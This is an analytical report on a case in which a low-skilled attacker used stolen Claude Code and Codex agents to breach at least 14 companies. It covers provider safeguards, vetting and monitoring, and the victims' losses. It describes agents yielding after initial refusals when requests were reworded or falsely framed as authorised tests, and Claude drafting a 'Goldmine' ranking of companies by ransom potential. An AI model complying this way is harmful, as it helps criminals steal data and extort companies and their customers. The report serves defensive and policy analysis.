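In his editor's note for OALABS, Sergei doubts that even humans can tell legitimate red team tasks from real hacking. He may well be right about individual tasks, but his own group seems to have had no difficulty reaching a verdict on the complete files. The group also knew, however, that the attacker was working from a hacked server.

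The researchers know how safeguards can hinder defenders because they ran into blocks while building ASF Triage. flyingpenguin writes that the researchers met more resistance than the attacker did. This may be true in proportion to the amount of work, but OALABS reports only "multiple" violations. The comparison is also uneven because a tool for reading an attacker's logs may show the model a lot of attack material.

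The researchers still finished the tool. If an attacker can get past a block by rewording, a defender often can too, so much of the harm to defenders is lost time, which matters more in an emergency. *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence drafted with Claude, describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked leading AI models to help reconstruct the attack, and they refused. The company's incident report lists Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

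These examples are a good argument against refusing more security work in general, but a weaker one against stricter rules on extortion or the sale of stolen data, which defenders rarely need help with. However, such rules would have applied too late to prevent the 14 breaches.

### Checking who is asking

If a request doesn't show whether the user has permission, a provider can look for it elsewhere, for example by reserving risky work for customers it has vetted. Anthropic argues for this in biology, where the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon, in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says an automated filter can't reliably identify a user's intent here, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic therefore largely agrees with the researchers about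 what a request can reveal, but concludes that providers need to know more about the customer.

Vetting might have helped. The developer whose installation the attacker stole would have had little reason to apply for access to hacking functions, and without that access a login stolen from the developer would have been no use for break-ins. But the attacker had other stolen installations, and a login taken from a vetted security tester would have passed any check made only at sign-up. Anthropic reports that some criminal groups have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

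Vetting also burdens honest users. A large security firm can easily prove what it does, but a student or independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them.

Even a vetted customer may not have permission to test a particular company, so an AI provider could also ask for proof of permission. It could have the target's owner place a code on the company's website, as many online services do to confirm that a customer controls a domain. This attacker would have struggled to place such a code on the sites of 14 companies before he had broken in. The check would be awkward for tests that involve systems hosted by other firms, and the provider would have to recognise when an agent was about to touch a live target. The check need not affect people who study malware or old logs, as OALABS was doing.

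VPNCentral recommends that companies using AI agents look for repeated claims of an authorised test that don't match any record of one. A company has those records for its own systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI generally don't.

### Watching accounts over time

A provider can also judge a customer by months of activity instead of one request at a time. Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker. The company's safeguards were less consistent when the hacker spread the work over smaller sessions, because each piece could look harmless. Someone with access to all the sessions would have had a better chance of recognising their purpose.

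Both companies do some of this. According to VPNCentral, OpenAI uses automated monitors to detect suspicious cyber activity in Codex. Anthropic says that when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who fail.

This attacker's activity gave such systems plenty to detect. If he used the developer's account, its use changed within weeks from building websites to breaking into companies, and he later asked about ransoms. Neither provider is reported to have suspended a login, but he could have carried on anyway with his spare installations.

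Stolen logins make monitoring harder because, as Anthropic notes, the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. One hacktivist in its report rotated stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A sudden change in how someone uses an account is still a warning sign, but a developer who moves into security work would show the same kind of change, and a consultancy that tests many clients' security could look much like this attacker.

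For these reasons, monitoring is better suited to deciding whom to ask for proof than whom to ban. It also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider must keep their conversations long enough to review them. And a ban may not last. Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but they were back within days.

### Would attackers switch to open-weight models?

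Sergei writes that less restrictive models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could "likely" replicate all the activity in the OALABS report. flyingpenguin is more certain and claims the attacker could have got the same result with Qwen 3.6, another open-weight model, on local hardware. Neither describes trying this attacker's prompts on another model.

Most of flyingpenguin's evidence is about finding flaws in software. In one example, Security Research Labs ran Qwen 3.6 on a laptop and matched the findings of leading models in under ninety minutes. Finding flaws is a different job from breaking into live systems on behalf of a beginner who can't correct the agent's mistakes.

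There is better evidence that criminals are interested in switching to open models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) shows forum users advising others to run these models themselves to avoid monitoring. However, Axios reports that Cisco Talos found the hackers in its collection of logs mostly used closed models, which people can normally reach only through a provider's service. This could mean that closed models are better or easier to use, but the hackers also had little reason to switch because they were getting past the safeguards easily. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if refusals became much stricter.

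Anthropic gives examples of people switching models when safeguards get in their way, although not always to an open-weight model. The biology platform sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Employees of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, who were trying to copy the cyber abilities of leading models, gave up on Anthropic's Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

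Users who switch models after a refusal may also get less help. Anthropic's filters confined a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models, which the company estimates were much less useful than its stronger ones would have been. Stricter refusals can therefore reduce harm even when the user goes elsewhere, if the alternative is less useful.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, an attacker refused by Opus 4.5 in February 2026 could have switched to open-weight models about as good as the closed ones of August 2025. The September 2025 espionage campaign showed that closed models of roughly that age could already do much of an intrusion. But the people directing them were far more skilled than this attacker, so he might have breached fewer companies with open-weight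 models.

By the same estimate, open-weight models in June, when Sergei was writing, matched the closed models of December 2025, roughly Opus 4.5's generation. His claim is more plausible for someone starting in June than in February.

Anyone testing the claim should run Kimi's files directly, because a test through Moonshot's service could have measured Claude instead. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers.

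flyingpenguin also argues that an attacker with a local model "leaves nothing" for investigators. That is too strong. The agent programs kept the logs in this case, and one that uses an open-weight model can keep similar files. But the provider would have no record of its own, and nobody could cut off the attacker's access to the model. This is a real disadvantage of refusals that drive attackers away.

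### Withholding the newest models

An attacker can't use a false claim of permission on a model they can't access. Governments and companies were arguing about restricting access to models when the OALABS report appeared. On 12 June 2026, four days before the report, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

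The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's limits on certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

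The directive concerned different models from those the attacker used. flyingpenguin still treats the case as proof that restricting the newest models is the wrong policy, because a novice did so much damage with an older one. The post also cites Tom Uren, who used the case in the newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* to argue that governments should focus on tightening defences.

The case shows that withholding a new model won't prevent attacks that older models can already carry out, but it is much weaker evidence about what a new model would add. Claude used known flaws against these companies, whereas the government's concerns about Fable 5 included its ability to identify flaws. If open-weight models are six months behind, withholding a model could give companies about that long to find and fix their own flaws. Companies would benefit most if defenders could use the model in the meantime,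 but the June shutdown took it away from defenders too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

Neither company appears to have commented publicly on the case. Help Net Security, VPNCentral and TechRadar carry no statement about it from either one.

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes all of this attacker's recorded activity, but none of its cases matches him. One case also involves at least 14 victims, but the person responsible was a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political organisations. Anthropic may still have known about the amateur, because it published only its most notable and novel cases, and a beginner using known flaws might not have qualified.

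The misuse cases in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission), involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these newer models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Limited access could also explain why they appear in only one case. Fable 5 came out only on 9 June and was unavailable for more than two weeks soon afterwards, and Mythos 5 has never been open to the general public.

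Anthropic says it used lessons from each operation to strengthen its safeguards. It also admits that the safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in a group of Chinese surveillance cases. In one, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, much as it did with this attacker. Anthropic says it is using these findings in new safeguards and in training its models, but it doesn't report how well the changes work against false claims of permission.

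According to VPNCentral's summary of OpenAI's published guidance, the company trains Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. But much of what this attacker asked for wasn't clearly malicious.

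## The victims and the damage

OALABS writes that the attacker's folder contained tools, files and "logs detailing the breach of at least 14 companies". The press accounts don't give the companies' names, sectors, countries or sizes. ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Used in Cyber Attacks on 14 Companies* (2026), a summary of the coverage, lists the companies as "not specified".

Investigators can describe victims without naming them. According to The Japan Times (2025), Anthropic reported that a 2025 extortion campaign had targeted at least 17 organisations across government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, so the public could at least tell which kinds of services had lost data.

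The companies whose production databases and invoices were stolen were presumably operating businesses, and at least some of them had left known flaws unfixed for years. Small firms without security staff are more likely to do that, but large companies also lose track of old servers, so the unfixed flaws are weak evidence of the victims' size.

The damage could include unauthorized access, copied data, lost money, and the cost of repairing systems and notifying the people affected. The folder is good evidence of the access and copying, but poor evidence of financial losses and repair costs.

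### How firm the number is

The attacker breached at least 14 companies, and there may have been more. The folder OALABS received came from one server, and he had kept a copy of the developer's Claude on another machine, so records of some break-ins may be missing. He may also have breached companies without using an agent.

A minimum can still be too high if some of the entries are wrong, for example because Claude misidentified a machine's owner.

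The size of this risk depends on what OALABS counted as a breach, which the published accounts don't define. Kashif writes that the attacker "accessed data from" at least 14 companies. VPNCentral refers to their "compromise", which could mean only that he got into their systems. An it-daily article, *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*, reports "data exfiltration across at least 14 affected organizations", which would mean that all 14 lost data. But the article is a short summary of OALABS's findings and doesn't describe the individual thefts.

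OALABS had evidence beyond Claude's own reports of success, including the output of the commands. If Claude copied the stolen databases to the staging host, they may also have been in the folder, and a large database of real customers would be hard to mistake for a decoy. The press accounts don't mention whether the researchers found any such databases.

No victim, AI provider or police force is reported to have confirmed any of the 14 breaches, so the count rests on one group's analysis of the folder. It is probably about right, given how much evidence the researchers had. By contrast, Anthropic itself investigated the espionage campaign of September 2025, in which the attackers had used its model. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

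### What the attacker took

HEAL Security reports that Claude took invoices, financial records, personal information, passwords, API keys and cloud credentials, as well as the databases. VPNCentral lists administrators' login sessions among the things Claude looked for, so it is less certain that Claude took them.

The accounts don't include the number of records, the number of people in them or how many of the 14 companies lost a database. One production database may cover a few hundred customers and another several million, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of people affected.

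Some of the stolen data stays dangerous longer than the rest. A company that knows about the theft can make stolen passwords and keys useless by replacing them, but its customers can't change their dates of birth. Invoices show who pays whom and how much, which helps criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, a fraud called business email compromise. The victim of this fraud may work for a customer of the hacked company and know nothing about the breach.

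The attacker may also have targeted private individuals. According to HEAL Security, most of the agents' refusals involved money or came when attackers "targeted individuals and families". The article doesn't identify these people or describe any harm to them. He could have found them in the stolen databases. A count of companies wouldn't include them.

The copied data may have spread further than he intended. He worked on other people's servers, where any other intruder could have read what he stored. The owner who downloaded his folder and the researchers who received it now have whatever company data it contained. Cleaning the staging host removed one copy, but he could have kept others elsewhere.

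### The "Goldmine" ranking

Claude ranked companies by the ransom they might pay in a report it titled "Goldmine", with a projected dollar amount for each. OALABS describes the amounts as potential ransoms. HEAL Security calls them "estimated revenue potential", which could also include income from selling the data. Neither source gives the amounts or the number of companies ranked.

According to HEAL Security, the reports that Claude wrote on individual targets compared extortion, the sale of access, business email compromise and direct theft, and identified the most profitable method.

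A ranking like this could help a criminal decide whom to threaten first, even if the amounts were badly wrong. But it is nearly worthless as a measure of damage, because Claude was estimating what the attacker might gain. A company that refuses to pay a ransom may still spend a great deal on repairs, and one that pays may still lose customers. Adding up the estimates for different methods wouldn't make sense either, since a company that receives a ransom demand will probably change its passwords, leaving the attacker little access to sell.

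How Claude arrived at the amounts is also unknown. The stolen financial records could have indicated roughly what a company could afford, and Claude's training data probably included reports of past ransoms. But it would have had trouble finding out whether a company had good backups, insurance or a policy of never paying. Language models usually give a dollar figure when asked for one, even when they have little to base it on.

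Actual ransom demands are better evidence of losses than the "Goldmine" amounts, because there is no report that this attacker sent anyone a demand. In the 2025 extortion campaign, demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times, but the victims may have paid less than that or nothing.

### The bitcoin wallet

The largest sum mentioned in the coverage was on a payment server in the Lightning Network, a system for making fast bitcoin payments. HEAL Security reports that the server held close to 70 bitcoin, and Kashif puts the value of the cryptocurrency at $4 million.

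The attacker copied the server's wallet file, which normally contains the keys needed to spend the bitcoin. The file was encrypted and he didn't have the password. His attempts to open it failed.

The owner therefore suffered a break-in and the theft of a file, but no reported loss of bitcoin. The $4 million was the amount at risk and shouldn't be counted as a loss. Even with the password, the attacker might not have got all of it, because a Lightning node usually has some of its bitcoin committed to payment channels shared with other nodes.

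The owner may still lose the bitcoin. A thief with a copy of a wallet file can keep trying to open it, even if the owner changes the password on the original. Moving the bitcoin to a new wallet with new keys would make the stolen file useless, but the owner would have to know about the theft to do that. The accounts of the theft don't identify the owner, who may or may not be one of the 14 companies.

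### The 14 hacked machines

HEAL Security reports that the attacker turned to 14 machines he had already hacked, including government servers, for his attempts on the wallet. The article describes a task he gave Claude, so it isn't certain that all 14 were used.

These 14 machines are easily confused with the 14 companies, but the matching numbers are probably a coincidence. One company can own several machines, and some machines don't belong to a company. Kashif writes that the attacker took over "various personal servers", and government servers wouldn't normally belong to a company either.

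It isn't clear how many of the machines' owners are counted among the victims. Some may be, since he could have used computers at companies he had already breached. The government owners probably aren't, unless OALABS used "companies" loosely, as HEAL Security and TechRadar may have done when they wrote of 14 "organizations".

The developer whose Claude he stole and the friend of OALABS are also victims. If neither they nor any government body is among the 14 companies, at least 17 people and organisations had a system hacked. The total could be around 30 if each of the 14 machines had a separate owner who wasn't already counted, and higher if he stole the other Claude installations in his folder himself.

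The owner of a machine used this way may pay for the extra computing and face questions about attacks that seem to come from the machine's address. A government could have a more serious problem, because someone who can run programs on a server can often read the files on it. The coverage doesn't mention what was on the government servers, or which government or governments owned them.

### Whether the attacker made money

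The logs don't confirm that the attacker made money from the data or, according to Help Net Security, that he stole any funds. The it-daily article also calls this unclear.

TechRadar reported that OALABS "could not find evidence" of the data being sold on the dark web or used for extortion. This is probably a looser description of the same finding, since TechRadar relied on Help Net Security, which mentions only the logs. TechRadar's wording could give the impression that the researchers had searched criminal markets for the data.

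The lack of confirmation in the logs does not show that he earned nothing. He could have arranged a sale without using an agent, or made one after the owner copied the folder.

Some evidence suggests he hadn't earned much by then. He used the agents for so many things, including a CV, that he would probably have asked them for help with a ransom note or a message to a buyer, but the accounts mention neither. He also asked Codex how the market for stolen access works, which suggests he was new to it. HEAL Security says the logs also include job applications. These would fit someone without a large criminal income, but people with one also apply for jobs, and, as with the CV, it's unclear which user wrote them.

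The companies could have lost money even if he made none. A break-in can interrupt service or drive away customers, and other criminals may use data he left on an insecure server. None of the accounts reports a loss of this kind.

### Repairs and notification

The only recorded repair was by OALABS's friend, who cleaned the staging host. A company that learned of a break-in would have had to find out how the attacker got in, install the missing fixes and replace its passwords and keys. In many countries it would also have had to inform a regulator or the people whose personal data he had copied. Responding to a break-in can cost more than a ransom, but there is no public cost figure for any of the 14 companies.

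A company that never noticed the breach has spent nothing on repairs, but it may be worse off because its stolen passwords could still work and other attackers could use the same flaw.

None of the accounts reports that any of the 14 companies has come forward or been identified. ThreatCluster writes that "affected organizations" are investigating, which would mean that at least some of them know they were breached. This is weak evidence, because ThreatCluster gives no source and the other accounts mention no investigation.

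A company may also have announced a breach without anyone connecting it to this case. It might have seen from its records that someone had exploited a known flaw and copied a database, but it would have had no easy way to tell that Claude had done the work.

In the espionage case, Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. The press accounts don't mention whether OALABS contacted the 14 companies. It may have done so privately, but it had at most two weeks before publication. A company might well ignore an email from strangers who say they have its data, because extortion attempts often start that way.

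A warning from OALABS would have been unusually useful because Claude's reports described how the attacker got into each target and listed the credentials he found. The researchers could also have sent the list of victims to a national computer emergency response team, which helps organisations deal with attacks and often passes on such warnings. A company would be more likely to believe a warning from such a team, and OALABS wouldn't have had to name any victims publicly.

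## What the case shows about the skill an attacker needs

In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, OALABS researchers conclude from the logs that the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator". They say he only had to frame his prompts correctly, and that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution he "appeared to lack".

The case shows that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs only if the attacker had little skill, the agents did the work that normally takes skill, and he would have failed without them. The logs are strong evidence of how much of the work the agents did and fairly good evidence that he had little skill, but very weak evidence of how he would have done without them.

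### How unskilled the attacker was

The best-known evidence of the attacker's skill level is his prompts, which were often short, vague and misspelled. But experienced people also give short orders when they expect an assistant to know the routine. Cisco Talos's August 2026 study of recovered prompt logs describes a person who ran a bulk email platform and sometimes gave instructions as brief as "u do it". Talos rates this person as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but a much weaker programmer.

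An attacker's questions to an AI reveal more about his skill than his orders do. Talos judged that another person, who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, had little understanding of the program, partly because of the questions the person asked about it. The 14-company attacker asked a similar question when he asked Claude whether a target looked open to a break-in. An expert might ask that too, to save time, so one question is weak evidence. But the OALABS researchers had all of the more than 1,000 sessions, which should contain many such questions, so their judgement is better evidence than the few prompts the press has quoted.

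His carelessness is weaker evidence of low skill. He gave an agent his CV and inadvertently confirmed his home IP address, but technically able criminals can be careless too. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. That person exposed the address of one of their own servers and the login tokens for several messaging bots.

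The attacker also had some technical knowledge. He ran agents remotely on other people's servers and kept a stock of stolen installations. He probably broke into the developer's server without help from the Claude installation on it, unless he bought the access. None of this takes an expert, but a complete beginner would have struggled with some of it.

Running an intrusion and writing the software for it are different skills, which a single label may obscure. Cisco Talos rates them separately, and several people in its study were better at running operations than at programming. It is fair to call the 14-company attacker low-skilled, though not unskilled, because he may have been a weak programmer with some practical experience of servers.

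### What the models could do without an expert

The agents' part in the break-ins is well documented, but an expert can get good work out of a model by steering it. How much skill an attacker needs therefore depends partly on whether models of this generation could do skilled work without much help.

A test from January 2026 suggests that the models could do at least some of this work. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had agents write exploits in six scenarios, and they produced more than 40 different ones. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. The attacker's agents ran on Opus 4.5 and a close relative of GPT-5.2. However, an expert set up the test, so it is better evidence of what the models could do than of what a beginner could get them to do.

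The security company Forescout tested conditions closer to a beginner's. It found that Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit flaws "without complex prompts", which it says makes them accessible to inexperienced attackers. A year earlier, 93% of the models it tested had failed to develop exploits, while half of the models in the newer tests succeeded. The attacker's model was slightly older than Opus 4.6 and may have been somewhat less capable. Forescout sells protection against attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

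A test with a simple prompt is still easier than a real intrusion, where the agent has to deal with an unfamiliar network and an owner who may be watching. The OALABS logs are valuable because they come from real intrusions. Together with the tests, they make it unlikely that the attacker was supplying the expertise himself. OALABS suspects that another AI wrote his more polished prompts, in which case the expertise in those prompts wasn't his either.

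### Uplift and the missing comparison

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic considers uplift in speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an attacker works, how many victims they reach and how far they get into each one.

Measuring uplift requires a result with AI and a result without it, and this case has only the first. The logs would look the same whether the attacker would otherwise have breached none of the 14 companies or ten of them with other tools. In the first case, the agents account for all 14 breaches. In the second, they account for four, plus any time they saved and any extra data they found.

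He could plausibly have breached some companies without AI, because the agents used known flaws. Ready-made programs for exploiting such flaws existed long before coding agents, and hackers insultingly call people who run them without understanding them "script kiddies". An attacker in the Cisco Talos study also relied on old weaknesses. This person, whom Talos rates as an intermediate operator, compiled a list of 814 file-sharing programs that accepted an obvious password, and had up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency at once. The person used AI for other work on their servers, but the recovered conversations don't directly connect AI to the mining tools.

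Even with ready-made tools, the attacker who breached the 14 companies would have had to work out why an exploit failed and, when one succeeded, find the valuable data on a system he had never seen. Claude did both for him. It therefore probably helped him most once he was inside. He might have got into some of these systems anyway, but he would have had much more trouble finding and copying the data.

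Researchers could test this by recruiting people with little hacking experience, giving half of them an agent and the other half ordinary tools and the internet, and setting everyone to work on the same practice network. The difference between the groups' results would measure how much the agent helped beginners on average on that network. It wouldn't show what this attacker could have done, because he may have been more persistent or more experienced than the average recruit.

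His own history would be more useful for judging how much the agent helped him. The uplift would look small if investigators found that he had been breaking into companies for years before he stole an agent, and large if he had tried and repeatedly failed. The closest evidence is his break-in at the developer's server, but it is unclear how he managed it.

### Whose logs researchers get to study

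OALABS could study this attacker only because he was careless with his files, and Cisco Talos also relied on hackers' mistakes. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen malicious operations by looking for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform popular with hackers (Reuters, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*, Claims Journal, 2026).

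This produces a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how researchers found their cases. If the careful attackers missing from such studies tend to be more skilled, the studies make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are. The distortion may be small, because carelessness and low skill don't always go together. Axios reports that the Talos study included hackers of all skill levels.

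Successful attackers are also more likely to be noticed and written about, and this second selection effect matters more for the conclusion about skill. A beginner who spent a month with Claude and got nowhere would probably never come to anyone's attention, and there may be a great many such people for each one who succeeds. The OALABS case is good evidence that someone with little skill can breach many companies with an agent, but not that most people like him would.

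Anthropic can detect attackers through their use of Claude, even if they never expose a file. But it also chooses which cases to publish, and says that those in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

### How other attacks compare

Attacks using coding agents had already been publicly reported when this attacker began. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on the extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, in which Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. In November 2025, it reported on the espionage campaign it had first noticed that September. According to Anthropic, the roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

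Later cases involve individuals who reached many targets, such as the lone hacker behind the Mexican government breaches. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. The most prolific hacker Fagerland watched, a Chinese speaker, used agents to attack online shops and other company websites in four countries. According to Claims Journal, the hacker broke into more than 100 of over 1,200 sites.

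| Attack | Directed by | Result | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, reported August 2025 | A criminal | At least 17 organisations targeted | Claude Code |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | A small number of about 30 targets breached | Claude Code |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | A lone hacker | Nine agencies breached | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 |
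| The OALABS case, February to June 2026 | One person with little skill | At least 14 companies breached, attempts unknown | Claude Code and some Codex |
| European political organisations, spring 2026 | A lone hacktivist | At least 14 of 42 targets breached | Claude |
| Company websites, September to October 2026 | A Chinese-speaking hacker of unknown skill | More than 100 of over 1,200 sites breached | DeepSeek and Claude Code |

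The attackers' success rates don't match their skill. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets and the hacker in the October case into about 8%, while the state-sponsored group, presumably the best trained, succeeded only a few times. But that group chose some of the best-defended organisations and used older models. The number of victims depends heavily on the targets, so the 14 breaches can't be used to rank the amateur against other attackers.

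Breaches also vary widely in severity. SharkNinja, an appliance maker and one of the October victims, told Reuters that the hacker had reached a standalone site with only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The amateur copied entire company databases, so he may have done more harm per victim than a hacker who breached seven times as many companies.

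The amount of work behind each breach may also indicate skill. The Mexican case involved 34 sessions, fewer than four per agency, while the amateur averaged roughly 70 per company. He may have needed many more attempts because he knew less, but sessions vary too much in length for the comparison to prove it.

The most useful cost figures come from the October case, where Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is about $50 per successful break-in, or roughly $4 per site the agents tried, not counting servers or the hacker's time. The amateur may have paid nothing for his models, since he was using stolen logins.

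At these prices, a failed attempt costs an attacker little. Before agents, an intruder had limited hours and needed the judgement to choose promising targets. An attacker who can afford to try 1,200 sites needs less of that judgement. Heelan expects the number of tokens a group can use over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, to become the limit on its hacking.

The October hacker's instructions were also fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, so the hacker can't have guided the agents through each site. Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours of probing. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, then looked for related systems and found a subtle flaw in a control panel. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, called this "not script kiddie stuff". The October case is better evidence than the OALABS case that agents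 can carry out difficult attacks with little direction. But the short instructions outlined the hacker's preferred tactics, and an expert could have written them.

### Where skill still makes a difference

Cisco Talos's conclusion seems to conflict with that of OALABS. It found that an attacker's skill "largely determines" how effectively they can use AI. Novices in its study could write malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs were limited and the novices had trouble improving them. Skilled people built far more effective tools.

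Part of the difference comes from what the researchers studied. Many of the people in the Talos study were building software that had to keep working. On the bulk email platform, the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its earlier changes had caused. The operator noticed that some statistics were implausible and told the AI to investigate, which someone who knew less about email might not have done. The 14-company attacker only needed an exploit to work once, on a system its owner had neglected.

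Some people also failed despite having persistence and an agent. Talos describes a junior-to-intermediate security tester whose AI tried around 1.9 million passwords against a website without logging in once. Other people asked models to find serious flaws, gave them almost no direction and complained about the results. Their reports to companies that pay for such findings probably had little value.

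The amateur's known failures only partly fit this picture. He couldn't open the bitcoin wallet, but most experts couldn't open a well-encrypted file without the password either. He isn't known to have made money from the data, but selling it would have depended more on criminal contacts than on technical knowledge.

The Talos study also drew its conclusion about skill without comparing people of different abilities on the same task, so it could not separate skill from ambition. Skilled people may have attempted more ambitious projects. The researchers judged people's skill largely from the same files that contained their results, so someone whose project went badly may have looked less skilled for that reason.

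The two findings can both be right. An agent may help a beginner carry out routine break-ins and also help an expert carry out much more advanced attacks. In that case, AI lowers the minimum skill an attacker needs, but having more skill still helps.

### Anthropic's view and the NCSC's

In its September 2026 report, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic argues more broadly that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic says would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

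These cases are better evidence that attackers need fewer people than that they need less skill. The espionage operator's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state spying. Two people in a separate Chinese espionage operation were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company. The hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented flaw. Anthropic places this person among the "low-level" hacktivists whom AI has made far more dangerous, but doesn't show what the person could do before using AI.

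In the OALABS case, by contrast, the attacker does seem to have had little skill, but his attacks weren't very sophisticated. None of these cases clearly combines a beginner with an advanced attack, though the October case might if the hacker turned out to be a novice.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, puts more weight on what has stayed the same. In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), it reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency also said the tools the agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability.

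The same post nevertheless describes "an uplift in capability". The agent programs work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The two positions are mostly compatible because Anthropic is describing who can run a large campaign, and the NCSC is describing how the attackers get in. A lone criminal can use old methods against many organisations at a speed that once took a team. Anthropic agrees that the attacks are "familiar" but says that their economics have changed. The NCSC had already predicted in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, from January 2024, that AI would help relatively unskilled attackers by lowering the barrier to entry.

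They differ over the word "capability". The NCSC's remark concerns the typical attacker, who could already exploit a known flaw. For someone who couldn't, an agent that does it provides a new capability, even if the method is years old. The attacker who breached the 14 companies probably lacked the skill for at least part of the work. But the breaches also illustrate the NCSC's point, because the victims could have closed many of the openings he used by installing old fixes.

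The NCSC's assessment covered attacks it had already seen, and newer models may change it. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaws. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.
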